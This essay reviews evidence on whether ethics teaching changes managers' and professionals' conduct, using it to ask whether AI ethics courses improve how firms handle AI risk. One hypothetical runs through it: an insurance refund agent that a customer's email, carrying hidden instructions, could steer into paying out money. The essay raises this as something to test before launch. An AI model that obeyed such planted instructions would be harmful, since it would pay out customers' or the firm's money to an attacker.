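# Does teaching AI ethics to managers change how firms handle AI risk?

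## What would count as a change in how a firm handles AI risk

Courses in AI ethics teach managers what harm AI systems can do and how a firm can prevent it. Business schools, professional bodies and training companies sell them to executives, often under the label "responsible AI". That term also covers the policies, roles, checks and tools a firm uses to keep its AI systems fair, safe, private and accountable. The case for these courses depends on the assumption that managers who understand the risks will handle them better. A firm handles AI risk by listing its systems, testing them, limiting or refusing some uses, monitoring the rest, reporting incidents and fixing faults. Managers can learn a good deal from a course without their firm changing any of these practices.

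A hypothetical head of customer service at an insurance company finishes a two-day responsible-AI course on a Friday. On Monday she must decide whether to deploy an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own. This one would read customers' emails, look up their policies and pay refunds of up to $500 without anyone's approval. The supplier wants an answer by the end of the month, and her bonus depends partly on clearing the backlog.

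### From the classroom to the firm

For the course to prevent any harm, several things have to happen in order. The manager has to learn something new, such as that a customer can hide instructions in an email and that the AI agent may obey them. She has to judge that this matters for an agent that can pay out money. She has to decide to do something about it, perhaps test the agent with hostile emails before launch, and then do it in a week full of other work. The firm has to lend her a technician and accept a delay, and ideally make the test routine for later agents. Finally, the test has to catch a fault that would otherwise have cost somebody money.

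Companies that evaluate training usually sort the evidence with a scheme that Donald Kirkpatrick devised in the 1950s. *The Kirkpatrick Model*, a web page from Kirkpatrick Partners, which teaches the scheme today, lists four levels. Reaction is how favourable, engaging and relevant participants find the course. Learning is the knowledge, skill, attitude, confidence and commitment they gain from it. Behaviour is how far they apply what they learned at work, and results are the outcomes for the organisation. The insurance manager's steps fit these levels as follows.

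| Step | In the example | Kirkpatrick level | What could show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before the chain starts) | She enjoyed the course | 1, reaction | A feedback form |
| Knowledge | She knows that emails can carry hidden instructions | 2, learning | A test |
| Judgement | She sees that refunds are exposed | 2, learning | A marked case study |
| Intention | She plans a test with hostile emails | 2, learning (as commitment) | A survey |
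| Her conduct | She runs the test or asks for a delay | 3, behaviour | Test records, launch decisions |
| The firm's practice | Every new agent gets the same test | 4, results | Records across many systems |
| Harm avoided | Fewer customers lose money | 4, results | Losses, complaints, incidents |

Most evaluations measure only the outcomes near the top of this table. *A Meta-Analysis of the Relations Among Training Criteria* (Alliger, Tannenbaum and colleagues, 1998) cites American survey data from the mid-1990s showing that firms collected reactions to more than 90% of their courses, tested learning in about a third, looked at behaviour in about a tenth and measured results in almost none. The figures are old, but the reason for the pattern still applies, because feedback forms are much easier to collect than evidence of a change in a firm.

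Measures of training that are easy to collect are poor predictors of those that are harder to collect. Alliger and colleagues pooled 111 correlations from 34 studies. (A correlation of 0 means that two measures have no linear relation, and 1 means that they move together perfectly.) Liking a course had a correlation of 0.02 with what people had learned by the end of it, and learning had a correlation of 0.11 with later performance on the job. Trainees' opinions of whether the course would be useful predicted job performance slightly better than their test scores did, with a correlation of 0.18. Alliger and colleagues suggest that people who answer that question may be thinking about the workplace they are going back to. The insurance manager, for example, knows what her boss thinks of delays, which her exam does not measure.

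These correlations compare trainees with one another, so they do not show whether training works on average. If a course improved everyone's work by the same amount, the correlation between learning and performance could still be zero. The average effects are more encouraging. *Effectiveness of training in organizations*, a 2003 meta-analysis (a study that pools many earlier ones) by Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, found effects of about 0.6 of a standard deviation at all four levels, so the effect on the firm was about as large as the effect in the classroom. A standard deviation, or SD, is the usual spread of scores in a group, and 0.6 of one is a respectable effect.

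However, the averages come from different sets of studies, with 234 estimates for learning and only 26 for results, and the few programmes whose results were measured may well be the ones most likely to have had some. Grossman (2011), reviewing research on the transfer of training (the use on the job of what people learned in a course), reports from the same meta-analysis that effects were substantially smaller for later behaviour at work than for learning. Responsible-AI courses may also teach a manager to delay a launch that her firm wants, whereas a firm that trains its staff on new software wants them to use it right away.

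Psychologists have studied the middle of the chain, the step from intention to action, most closely. Sheeran and Webb (2016), in *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, estimate that people act on their intentions about half the time. In experiments that produced medium-to-large changes in intention, behaviour changed by only 0.36 SD. People forget, miss the opportunity, or pursue a competing goal instead. Sheeran and Webb also report a fairly simple remedy, the if-then plan ("if a supplier offers us an agent that can pay out money, then I will ask for the test results"), which improved follow-through by 0.65 SD across 94 studies compared with an intention alone. Much of this research concerns private habits such as exercise, diet and taking medicine, whereas a manager usually needs other people's agreement to act.

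### How much survives

A calculation with made-up numbers shows what this does to a course's effect. Suppose 80 managers take the course and half of them try to apply the lesson. Half of those 40 have any authority over an AI decision, and half of the remaining 20 win approval from the people above them. Then

½ × ½ × ½ = ⅛,

and 10 managers out of 80 change something. The first half is close to Sheeran and Webb's estimate. The other two are pure invention, and the real shares could be much higher or lower.

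Because the shares multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the result. A course that got all 80 managers to try would raise the result from one in eight to one in four, and so would keeping the same course but giving every manager who tries the authority to act. A real effect could also be hard to detect. If only one trainee in eight changes anything, the average effect across all trainees is one eighth of the effect on those who do, and a study needs about 64 times as many people to detect an effect one eighth the size. A small trial could therefore find no change at the level of the firm even if the course had an effect.

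The sum is too pessimistic in one respect, because it counts all managers equally when some managers' decisions have much wider effects than others'. If one of the 10 persuades her firm to test every agent before launch, that success may outweigh the 70 failures.

### Why trained managers cannot simply be compared with untrained ones

Selection bias makes it misleading to compare managers who took an AI ethics course with managers who did not. People who choose a course, and firms that pay for one, already differ from the rest. A manager who signs up may have worried about AI for years, and her firm may already have a risk team, either of which could make the course look more effective than it is. The bias can also run the other way, since trained managers will look worse than average if their firm booked the course after a scandal.

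Research on workplace wellness programmes gives an unusually clear measurement of the problem. For *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?*, Jones, Molitor and Reif recruited 4,834 employees of the University of Illinois and randomly assigned 3,300 to be offered a programme of health screening, a health questionnaire and activities such as fitness classes. The other 1,534 could not take part. They then analysed the programme in two ways, first by comparing employees who joined with those who didn't, and then by using the random assignment.

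Employees who completed the screening and questionnaire went to the campus gym on about 3.5 more days a year than colleagues who were offered the programme but did not complete them. Comparing employees by lottery result instead showed that the programme had roughly no effect on gym visits. Joiners' medical care also cost about $137 a month less than non-joiners', but the lottery comparison showed no detectable saving. The joiners were already healthier and spending less before the programme began. Adjusting for what the researchers knew about people beforehand removed only part of the bias, and the adjusted comparison still suggested that the programme added about two gym days a year. Controlling for industry and firm size may likewise not be enough to make a comparison of trained and untrained managers reliable.

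A randomised trial avoids selection bias because chance decides who is taught. With enough people in each group, keen and indifferent managers are spread about evenly between them, so a later difference can be attributed to the teaching. Trials can also randomise whole workplaces. J-PAL's *The limited impact of US workplace wellness programs on health*, a summary from a research network that specialises in randomised trials, describes a second wellness study, at the retailer BJ's Wholesale Club, that assigned whole worksites. Employees there reported more exercise and weight management, though their health and the firm's costs did not improve. J-PAL suggests that treating a whole site may have made it easier to change the workplace culture. Randomising whole firms or departments is also the more natural design for studying AI risk when the outcome is what the firm or department does.

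When researchers can't use a lottery to decide who is taught AI ethics, a rule change can sometimes create comparable groups. Suppose a professional body adds an AI ethics paper to its exam in January. People who qualified in December are probably much like those who qualified in February, except that only the later group had to study the subject. A researcher can follow both groups for years. This natural experiment depends on the two groups being alike, so it fails if, for example, candidates rushed to sit the old exam to avoid the new paper.

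A trial with random assignment can still measure the wrong thing. Very few studies of ethics teaching have looked at behavior recorded by someone other than the student. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer set out to run the first controlled study of this kind on ordinary university classes. They divided 1,332 students between discussion sections on the ethics of eating meat and on charitable giving, then obtained campus restaurant receipts for 495 of them. The share of larger purchases that contained meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group. The assignment was only partly random, and the teaching assistants chose their topics, so vegetarians led all the meat sections. Still, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer also found a drop in meat eating when they followed up with 730 more students in *Students Eat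 Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*.

So teaching about ethics can change conduct, but not reliably, even on the same subject. *Effectiveness of a theory-informed documentary to reduce consumption of meat* (Mathur, Peacock and colleagues, 2021) reports three randomised experiments in which people's behaviour did not change even when their intentions changed by a very large amount. Lunch is also an easy case, because the student who decides against a burger needs nobody's permission and can choose again the next day. The insurance manager may face only one such decision a year, and a supplier, a boss and a bonus may all be reasons to decide the other way.

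### Signs that a firm has changed

To apply these methods to AI risk, a researcher needs something to count. The *AI RMF Core* (2023) is part of a voluntary framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published and is now revising. It is useful here because it describes what an organisation should have in place, and much of that leaves evidence.

An inventory of AI systems is the most basic sign of change, because a firm cannot test an agent it does not know it has. The next sign is testing before deployment, which NIST recommends repeating regularly while a system is in operation. At the insurance company, a dated record of the hostile emails and the agent's replies would count, but a policy promising "rigorous testing" would not.

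Refused or delayed launches are stronger evidence, since the firm gives something up. NIST expects an early go/no-go decision on whether to design, develop or deploy a system, and *Manage*, a chapter of its companion playbook, calls for a formal decision on whether development or deployment should proceed. If a firm's review has never rejected a proposal, either every proposal was good or the review is a formality. Monitoring systems after launch and identifying incidents are also signs of change. The number of days between a fault and its report is fairly easy to measure.

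Each of these can mislead on its own. A firm may well report more incidents after a good course because staff have learned to recognise them, and a naive evaluation would conclude that the course had made the firm's AI more dangerous. An inventory can grow because the firm started to count properly or because it bought more systems. The harm itself would be the best measure, but serious harm is so rare in any one firm that a researcher might wait years to see a difference. The evidence would be much stronger if several signs changed together in firms that took the course because of a lottery or a rule change.

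### Missing knowledge or missing authority

People who expect courses to work and people who expect little from them disagree mainly about what holds managers back.

On one view, what managers lack is knowledge. AI agents are new and fail in ways that ordinary software does not. A manager who has never heard of hidden instructions in emails will not ask about them, however much she cares about her customers and however good her incentives are. Knowledge may also give her some authority, since she has a better chance of getting the delay she wants if she can explain exactly how someone could rob the agent. If this view is right, trained managers should act differently even where their pay and powers stay the same, and those who knew least should change most.

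The other view is that managers mostly know enough already, or could quickly find out, and that incentives and authority decide what they do. Pappas and Berne, in *Engineering Capabilities for Ethical Development*, a 2026 paper on teaching engineers, object that ethics education has treated misconduct as a "knowledge problem". They report that measures of moral judgement explain only about 10 to 15% of the variation in moral behaviour, and that people who keep quiet at work have often judged the risks of speaking up sensibly. Their own data come from 84 undergraduates, whom they did not follow into jobs, so their argument about workplaces rests on other people's research. On this view, test scores will rise after a course, but launch decisions will not change until managers have the authority to refuse a launch and are no longer paid for speed.

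In its framework, NIST asks for staff who are "empowered, responsible, and trained" and puts responsibility for decisions about AI risk on executive leadership, without choosing between the two views. Both could be partly right. In that case the effects would multiply as in the calculation above, and neither the course nor the veto would do much alone, because a manager has to recognize when to stop a launch and have the power to stop it. A trial could test this by giving some managers the course, some the veto, some both and some neither.

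## Ethics courses in business schools: what the pooled studies found

Business schools were teaching ethics decades before anyone offered a course on AI ethics, and they teach many of the same people. If managers mainly lack knowledge, these older courses should have had some effect. By the late 2000s the AACSB, an association that accredits business schools, required schools to teach ethics but did not specify how they should teach it or check the results. Some teachers proposed courses based on Aristotle's account of virtue, some preferred psychologists' theories of moral development, and others used no particular theory.

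Waples, Antes and colleagues pooled evaluations of business ethics courses in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Business Ethics Instruction* (2009). They started with about 200 articles, but many gave no standard deviations or barely described the teaching, and only 25 studies met their criteria. Those 25 yielded 38 separate results covering 6,791 people, at least three quarters of them students. The average effect was 0.29 standard deviations, and Waples and colleagues concluded that business ethics teaching was "at best minimally effective".

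### How large is an effect of 0.3?

An invented exam makes the number easier to picture. Students who have not taken the ethics course average 60 points, and their scores have a standard deviation of 10. Students who have taken it average 63. The effect size, known as Cohen's d, is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation:

d = (63 − 60) ÷ 10 = 0.3.

If the scores follow a bell curve, the average trained student scores above about 62% of untrained students. A course with no effect would leave that figure at 50%. The two groups still overlap a great deal, so a randomly chosen trained student would outscore a randomly chosen untrained one only about 58% of the time.

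The 62% describes scores on whatever test the researcher chose, so it doesn't measure how many students would act differently at work. It also isn't the share of students who learned something.

The courses' effects also varied widely around the average of 0.29, so the average is a poor guide to the effect of any one school's course. After allowing for chance, the effects had a standard deviation of 0.42, which is larger than the average. If these effects also followed a bell curve, about a quarter of the courses would have had an effect below zero.

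### What the courses improved

Much of the variation depends on what the researchers measured. The table gives the averages that Waples and colleagues found for each kind of outcome. The last column is calculated from those averages in the same way as the 62% above.

| Outcome | Number of results | Average effect (d) | Share of untrained people the average trained person outscores |
|---|---|---|---|
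| Moral reasoning | 10 | 0.76 | 78% |
| Views of other people's ethics | 5 | 0.37 | 64% |
| Judgements of whether an action is ethical | 9 | 0.24 | 59% |
| Awareness of ethical issues | 2 | 0.24 | 59% |
| Views of one's own ethics | 8 | 0.17 | 57% |
| Predicted actions | 2 | −0.86 | 19% |

Moral reasoning improved far more than any other outcome, probably in part because of how researchers tested it. Most used the Defining Issues Test, a questionnaire by the psychologist James Rest in which people read about a dilemma and rate which considerations matter most. People score higher if they give more weight to principles and less to self-interest or keeping the rules. The test and several business ethics courses grew out of Lawrence Kohlberg's theory that moral reasoning develops in stages, so students who spent a term discussing dilemmas in Kohlberg's terms had practiced the kind of reasoning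 the test measures.

That closeness between lesson and test affects the overall average. The moral reasoning results come from about 16% of the people in the pool but contribute about 40% of the average effect. Without them, the average falls from 0.29 to about 0.20. The two results from a survey on ethics in real estate averaged 1.54, the largest effect for any single test. Izzo, who wrote the survey, also evaluated ethics teaching for salespeople, and the pool includes those evaluations.

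A test close to the lesson is a good way to find out whether students learned it, but it doesn't show whether they will use it. On that question, Waples and colleagues are sceptical of their own best result. They cite Linda Treviño, a researcher on business ethics, for the view that moral reasoning has little bearing on managers' real decisions because so many outside forces act on them.

Self-reports have a different weakness. A student who has just finished an ethics course knows which answers will please the teacher, so she may rate herself as more ethical without having changed. She may also rate herself lower because the course raised her standards. The small effect of 0.17 on people's views of their own ethics could come from either tendency, or from the two offsetting each other.

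Only two of the 38 results are classed as ethical behaviour. Waples and colleagues defined that category as the selection of predicted ethical actions, which means choosing a response to a described situation. The pool therefore has no category for conduct observed at work. The average of the two results is strongly negative, but they cover just 251 people, far too few to show that ethics courses make people less ethical.

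### Whether weak studies inflate the average

The better-designed studies in this pool found larger effects, the opposite of what we would expect if the positive results came from careless research. Studies that tested people before and after the course and had an untaught comparison group found an average effect of 0.55. Before-and-after studies without a comparison group found 0.42, and studies that tested people only afterwards found 0.23. Three psychologists also rated the quality of each design. Studies they rated poor had an average effect of −0.10, while those they rated above average had an average effect of 0.71.

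Waples and colleagues take this to mean that good designs detect gains that poor designs miss. They may be right, though researchers who plan an evaluation carefully may also teach a better course, or write a test that fits the course more closely. The ten results from other designs averaged 0.03, or practically nothing. This was a mixed group that included studies following students over a longer period, so the average doesn't prove that the effects fade. But James Weber's 1990 review, which covered only four studies, had already found them to be short-lived.

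Voluntary courses also had a larger average effect (0.57) than compulsory ones (0.28). People who choose an ethics course may learn more from it because they care about the subject, in which case the same course would have less effect on colleagues who are required to take it. The two results for teaching aimed at compliance averaged only 0.12, based on 64 people. Companies that buy responsible-AI teaching to satisfy a legal or internal requirement should probably expect an effect closer to 0.28 than to 0.57.

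### Why some summaries call the effect minimal and others moderate

In *Evidence Review of Business Ethics Interventions*, Gulseren and Turner (2019) reviewed six meta-analyses of ethics teaching for a leadership centre at the University of Calgary's business school. They describe the effects as minimal to moderate, which sounds more favourable than what Waples and colleagues concluded in 2009, partly because the two reviews label effect sizes differently. Waples and colleagues used the conventional marks of 0.2 for a small effect, 0.5 for medium and 0.8 for large. Gulseren and Turner call anything below 0.3 minimal and anything from 0.3 to 0.7 moderate. On their scale, a course with an effect of 0.29 is minimal and one with an effect of 0.31 is moderate, although the second course moves the average student past less than one more person in a hundred than the first does.

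A bigger reason is the choice of outcomes. The main successor to the 2009 study, a 2017 meta-analysis of business ethics teaching by Medeiros and colleagues, covered many of the same studies and added newer ones. According to Gulseren and Turner, the average effect was 0.46 for outcomes that Medeiros and colleagues classed as behavioural and 0.16 for those they classed as attitudes. Ethics teaching therefore looks moderately effective if judged by the behavioural outcomes but minimally effective if judged by attitudes.

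Medeiros and colleagues class ethical decision-making, moral behaviour and moral reasoning as "behavioural" outcomes, so a student can score well on one by answering questions about a written case. The Calgary review similarly recommends that the business school measure "moral behaviours such as moral decision-making". A manager who hears that ethics courses have a moderate effect on behaviour would naturally take this to mean conduct at work.

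The larger pool also changed the ranking of outcomes. Moral reasoning had clearly the largest effect in the 2009 meta-analysis but only a minimal one in 2017, according to Gulseren and Turner's summary. Ethical decision-making was now the only outcome with a large effect. The averages for particular outcomes therefore probably depend a good deal on which few studies are in the pool.

Statistical technique moves the numbers as well. Waples and colleagues corrected their effects, where they could, for the unreliability of the tests, by dividing each effect by the square root of the test's reliability. They put the reliability of the Defining Issues Test at 0.76, so a measured effect of 0.55 becomes

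0.55 ÷ √0.76 ≈ 0.63.

Correcting for measurement error is standard and sensible, since a noisy test makes any real difference look smaller. But a team that skips the correction will get a smaller average from the same data.

Finally, the summaries cover different students. Meta-analyses of ethics teaching in the sciences tend to find moderate average effects, as do trials that include schoolchildren. One analysis of randomised trials, from primary school to university, found that ethics teaching had an average effect of 0.54 SD on outcomes such as moral judgement and motivation. A larger review of 92 trials in 20 countries, led by Geetanjali Basarkod of the Australian Catholic University, also found that ethics education works, according to the Australian Catholic news site CathNews. Randomisation makes this evidence stronger than most of the evidence from business schools, but the results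 are less informative about executives, who are much older than schoolchildren and have careers and targets to consider.

The reviews overlap so much that their number overstates the amount of evidence. The 2017 meta-analysis reused studies from the 2009 one, and the Calgary review relied on both. A later synthesis used the averages from eight meta-analyses and three quantitative reviews to advise teachers. Combining the same studies again adds no observations of conduct beyond those the original researchers collected.

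### The best methods, and what they are best at

For anyone designing an AI ethics course, these reviews fairly consistently recommend having students take an active part. Waples and colleagues found an average effect of 0.55 for courses with four or more kinds of learning activity and 0.23 for those with fewer. Courses built around cases averaged 0.54, compared with 0.39 for traditional classroom teaching. The larger pool of studies supports active teaching in general but shows no advantage for cases over lectures. The table shows some of the averages from Medeiros and colleagues, as reported by Gulseren and Turner.

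| Feature of the course | Effect on decisions, reasoning and behaviour | Effect on attitudes, awareness and judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Lectures | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| Case studies | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Debates | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| 4 to 9 hours of teaching | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| 45 hours or more | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| MBA students | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Working professionals | 1.11 | 0.13 |

In the left-hand column, working professionals gain most, and a day of teaching appears to do more than a whole term. Results in the right-hand column vary much less, and professionals do slightly worse there than MBA students. Debates look excellent in the left-hand column but weak in the right-hand one. If a method simply made people more ethical, one would expect it to help with both kinds of outcome.

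These comparisons are also vulnerable to selection, because nobody assigned course lengths at random and short courses may differ from long ones in many other ways. The 2009 pool also shows how a handful of studies can produce several apparent lessons. Its courses lasting less than a month averaged 1.04, those of one to four months 0.44, and those of five months or more 0.31. Workshops and seminars, courses meant for professional development, and courses that packed their practice into one block each averaged 1.66. Each of these three categories contains three results from 287 people, so they are almost certainly the same studies under different labels. If those workshops are among the five short courses, as seems likely, the other two short courses averaged about 0.4, no better than the courses of one to four months.

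The findings about content have a similar flaw. Waples and colleagues advise teachers to cover ethical standards, typical problems and strategies for dealing with them, because courses that did so had positive effects and courses that did not had an average effect of −0.14. But the −0.14 appears to come from the same five results for each topic. Something evidently went wrong in those five cases, and the missing topics may or may not have been the cause.

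Discussion is the best-supported teaching method because researchers have tested it in randomised trials. In these trials, which ranged from primary school to university, students who discussed ethical questions gained more than those who only listened or read. The advantage held in trials that compared one kind of ethics class with another. CathNews reports that Basarkod's review found no clear evidence that lectures or readings work on their own. Basarkod suggests that discussion helps students engage more actively and understand other people's perspectives. On this evidence, a recorded lecture on responsible AI followed by a quiz would be a poor choice.

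These comparisons of teaching methods mostly use results from tests and questionnaires. Teachers can use them to decide how to get students to recognise and reason about a moral problem, but the comparisons cannot show that a debate will make a manager more likely to stop a launch than a lecture would.

Giving Voice to Values, a curriculum by Mary Gentile, aims more directly at conduct. Students start from the assumption that they already know what is right and practise saying it to a boss or colleague who disagrees. *Teaching Ethics*, a guide from Ethical Systems, an organisation that promotes research on business ethics, describes the approach as widely used but claims only that it might measurably affect later behaviour. The approach fits what psychologists know about if-then plans, since a student who has rehearsed an objection has a response ready when it is needed. It also makes sense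 for AI risk, where the hard part may be telling an impatient director that an AI agent has not passed its tests.

### Experiments that observed behaviour

Ethical Systems' open questions include how to assess the effects of ethics classes and how to follow students for years afterwards. A few researchers have observed what students do soon after a class, instead of relying on what students say about themselves.

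Accounting is a useful subject for such a test because so much of the job is reporting numbers honestly. In a study published in 2009, two researchers compared students on a master's course in accounting that had recently introduced an ethics programme. The fourth-year students had just completed the programme, while the fifth-years had passed through the course too early to take it. Both groups then took part in an experiment where they could make more money by misreporting. Some students reported anonymously, and others knew that their classmates would see what they had done.

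Trained students misreported significantly less than untrained students when reports were public, but at nearly the same rate when reports were anonymous. The researchers concluded that the programme could change students' behaviour even if it had not given them values that they would act on in private.

This is better evidence on conduct than any questionnaire, because students could earn real money by lying. It is weaker than a randomised trial, because the two groups were in different years and only one had just been thinking about ethics for a course. A general difference in honesty between the year groups seems unlikely to explain the result, because it should also have appeared in the anonymous reports. But the fifth-years might have cared less about their classmates' opinions, perhaps because they would soon be leaving. The trained students also knew that their classmates had sat through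 the same lessons and would recognise a dishonest report.

If that last explanation is right, an ethics course works partly by giving a group a shared standard, and it needs an audience to have its effect. The manager at the insurance company is in something like the anonymous condition if she approves the refund agent alone and nobody reads her reasons. Her firm could bring her closer to the public condition by recording launch decisions and showing them to colleagues who have taken the same course. Teaching a whole department and publishing its decisions internally might then achieve more than sending one enthusiast to a seminar, but the experiment tested students' reports, so a company would have to try this for itself.

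The result is also a reason to distrust questionnaires that students hand to their teacher. The teacher sees the answers, so they too may well reflect how students behave when someone is watching.

The meat-ethics study by Schwitzgebel and colleagues does suggest that a class can affect choices outside the teacher's sight. The drop they found in purchases containing meat, from 52% to 45%, converts roughly to the same scale as the pooled results. A purchase either contains meat or does not, and when the two are about equally common the standard deviation is close to 0.5. The effect is then

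(0.52 − 0.45) ÷ 0.5 = 0.14.

This effect is about half the average that Waples, Antes and their co-authors found for business ethics courses. The comparison is rough, because the unit of analysis is purchases here and people in their meta-analysis, but it gives some idea of how large a successful change in conduct might be.

Two differences help explain why the meat class changed private lunches but the accounting programme did not change anonymous financial reports. The meat class dealt with one specific act that was easy to avoid. The accounting programme covered professional ethics more broadly, and honesty in the experiment meant giving up money. AI ethics courses can be as specific as the meat class, for example by teaching managers to demand test results for any agent that can make payments, but they can't as easily reduce what managers give up by acting on the lesson.

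Researchers studied both groups while they were at university, the accounting students in an experiment and the philosophy students as they bought lunch on campus. Neither project followed its students into jobs. Researchers have since studied American investment advisers at work, whose misconduct is publicly recorded.

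## Ethics in professional licensing: investment advisers and accountants

An American investment adviser who forges a client's signature, or just fails to warn a client about a risk, may be listed in BrokerCheck, a public online database on the background of brokers, advisers and their firms. Researchers can use these misconduct records to study what advisers do at work without asking them.

Advisers also have to pass an exam. NASAA, an association of securities regulators, designs one that candidates must pass to get a state license both to sell securities and to represent an investment adviser. According to NASAA's *Series 66 Exam Study Guide* (2023), part of the exam covers technical material, such as how capital markets work. The rest covers rules and ethics, including which records advisers must keep, what pay they may accept, when they may hold a client's money, and their fiduciary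 duty to act in the client's interest instead of their own.

Rules and ethics made up 80% of the investment adviser exam until January 2010, when the share fell to 50% after calls for more technical training. Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter (2020), in *Can ethics be taught?*, used the change as a natural experiment. They studied nearly 1.2 million people who worked at American brokerage firms between 2007 and 2017, and found that advisers who had passed the older exam were a quarter less likely to commit misconduct than those who had passed the newer one.

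### How the comparison works

Kowaleski and colleagues compared advisers who worked for the same employer in the same location and year, and they also allowed for differences in experience and qualifications. For example, they might compare two advisers in a firm's Denver office in 2014, one who passed the exam in late 2009 and one who passed in early 2010. The two would have similar clients and the same regulators. A corrupt firm or a bad year on the stock market should therefore affect both groups about equally.

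Selection is harder to rule out. Candidates who were weak at finance may have hurried to sit the older exam, and the newer one may have favoured a different kind of person. Kowaleski and colleagues conclude that differences in who qualified do not explain the result. Candidates had spent an average of five years in the industry before they passed, so many already had a record, and the exam mattered most for those whose records were clean. The result is therefore unlikely to have arisen just because the newer exam let in more known offenders. However, people with clean records can still differ in ways that a database doesn't capture, and those who qualified before 2010 started out at a different point in the financial crisis.

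Matching advisers by employer may also hide part of the older exam's benefit. If that exam made people more likely to avoid or leave a corrupt firm, comparing colleagues will miss the misconduct they avoided by working elsewhere.

### Cases per thousand advisers

How many cases "one-fourth" amounts to depends on how common misconduct is. Sutherland (2020), in *Study finds ethics can be taught*, an article for general readers, reports that about 8% of financial representatives and advisers have some misconduct on their records, or 80 in every thousand. That figure covers whole careers, whereas the exam's estimated effect is on the chance of misconduct in any given year, so converting one into the other takes an assumption. Suppose the records took ten years to build up, with no repeat offenders. Eight people in every thousand would then offend each year. If that is the rate for advisers who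 passed the newer exam, the rate for those who passed the older one would be

8 − (¼ × 8) = 6.

The older exam would prevent two cases a year per thousand advisers, or about 20 over ten years. These figures are rough, because the ten-year period is hypothetical and the 8% includes people who passed either version of the exam and others who took neither. Ethics coverage fell in 2010, so the change in these figures is a rise from six cases a year to eight, or one third.

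The difference between six and eight cases of misconduct per thousand is about 0.02 standard deviations. The average effect of business ethics courses is 0.29, measured mostly with tests and questionnaires. Changes in rare events look trivial in standard deviations because nearly everyone behaves acceptably in a given year, whatever they studied. A client would probably still value a drop from eight cases to six, which is a quarter less misconduct.

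Small studies have almost no chance of detecting such a difference. At the yearly rates above, a researcher would need to follow about 27,000 advisers in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of finding it. A business school that teaches executives in classes of 40 would need 675 classes, plus a comparison group of 27,000 executives who had not taken the course. Serious AI incidents may well be even rarer.

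### More than knowing the rules

Advisers who took the older exam may have broken fewer rules by accident because it taught them more rules. To check this, Kowaleski and colleagues looked separately at fraud, theft and deception, which advisers would know were wrong without an exam. MIT Sloan's *Can ethics be taught?* (2019), a press release about the study, reports a similar pattern for these offences. The researchers infer that the exam affected what conduct advisers considered acceptable.

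That is a reasonable inference, but the advisers may not have become more conscientious. In the same release, Sutherland suggests that ethics training can make people value their reputations more and make misconduct psychologically harder. An adviser who has spent weeks studying what regulators prohibit may just be more aware of the consequences of getting caught. Some may even have learned to break rules undetected, in which case the database would overstate the improvement.

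Another possibility is that the exam helped advisers notice when they were making an ethical decision. In *Can ethics be taught?* (Roddel, 2019), a University of Notre Dame article, Kowaleski calls it surprising that the study found any effect, because business people often fail to recognise such decisions and rely on intuition or on weighing costs and benefits. If so, an AI ethics course should spend much of its time on ordinary moments when a manager can create a risk, such as approving a supplier's default settings.

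### Which advisers responded

The least experienced advisers responded most, while those who had spent several years in the industry or had committed misconduct before taking the exam responded least or not at all. Kowaleski and colleagues describe the exam as "priming", meaning that early exposure to rules and ethics prepares people to behave well later.

Experienced advisers changed their conduct least, which is discouraging for ethics courses aimed at executives, most of whom have worked for decades. In the pooled studies of business ethics courses, however, working professionals improved more than students on tests of decisions and reasoning. Professionals may be good at learning the answers but slow to change their habits.

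AI may be a partial exception. An adviser with ten years in the industry has had time to form habits about fees, disclosure and clients' money, which the exam covers. The insurance manager from the earlier example may have run a customer service department for just as long without ever approving an AI agent. She is closer to a new adviser if people become hard to influence through experience with the particular decision, but closer to an experienced one if the cause is years spent under sales targets. The adviser study cannot separate these explanations.

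The version of the exam an adviser had passed made less difference at firms where misconduct was common. The researchers suggest that misconduct spreads between colleagues and limits what training can do.

These results give some support to both views of what holds managers back. Conduct differed even between colleagues at the same employer, and the difference was largest among the least experienced, which fits the view that people lack knowledge. But knowledge alone can't easily explain the fall in theft, and people who stress incentives would have predicted the weak effect at the worst firms. An adviser, like the students choosing lunch, can do the right thing without anyone's permission, so this evidence probably makes teaching look more effective than evidence about AI will.

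### Leaving a bad employer

Advisers who had passed the older exam were also more likely to leave employers in trouble. In 2016 the public learned that Wells Fargo had opened millions of fake accounts to generate fees and meet sales targets. Among the bank's advisers, those whose exam had covered more ethics were the most likely to leave after the scandal broke.

In *Can ethics be taught?*, an MIT Sloan magazine article, Walsh reports that advisers who had passed the older exam were 6.5% more likely than those who had passed the newer one to leave firms that later had a major scandal. If 100 of every 1,000 advisers with the newer exam left such a firm, about 106 or 107 of every 1,000 with the older exam would leave. That is a small difference for any one firm, but across the industry such departures predicted scandals the following year. Sutherland points out that employees often see early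 signs, such as aggressive selling or a failure to discipline offenders.

The exam apparently led some advisers to leave their firms, which may have been worse off for losing some of the people most likely to object. An AI ethics course could have the same mixed result if a manager fails to get a dangerous product delayed and resigns, and her replacement approves it. An evaluation that tracked only the graduates would count her as a success because she now works at a more careful firm, but it would not measure the effects on her old firm's remaining staff and customers.

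A firm could still use this pattern. If managers who have taken a serious course on AI risk start leaving one division faster than the others, the board should find out why.

### What the exam change leaves open

Both groups of advisers studied rules and ethics, so the result compares more coverage with less. It does not estimate the effect of teaching ethics to people who have never studied it. That effect could be larger than one-fourth if the first few hours of study produce most of the benefit, or smaller if candidates take a subject seriously only when it makes up most of the exam.

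The study also cannot separate ethics from rules. An exam question about when an adviser may hold a client's money has a definite legal answer, and an adviser who gets it wrong in practice can be punished. The exam is therefore much more like the part of an AI course that would teach managers which uses of AI the law forbids and what records they must keep than like a seminar on fairness and human dignity.

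The share of technical questions also rose from 20% to 50%, which may explain some of the difference in misconduct. Advisers who learn more about complicated products may sell more of them, and clients who lose money on them tend to complain. This would not readily explain the difference in theft, but it might explain part of the other differences. Sutherland also notes that more technical knowledge may have led to better recommendations, which the study did not measure.

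Designers of AI courses must similarly divide time between how the technology works and what managers owe the people it affects. The technical material is more useful here than it was for advisers' honesty, because managers need it to recognise the risks. Still, the adviser study is a reason not to assume that technical teaching can replace teaching about duties without any loss.

### Required ethics hours for accountants

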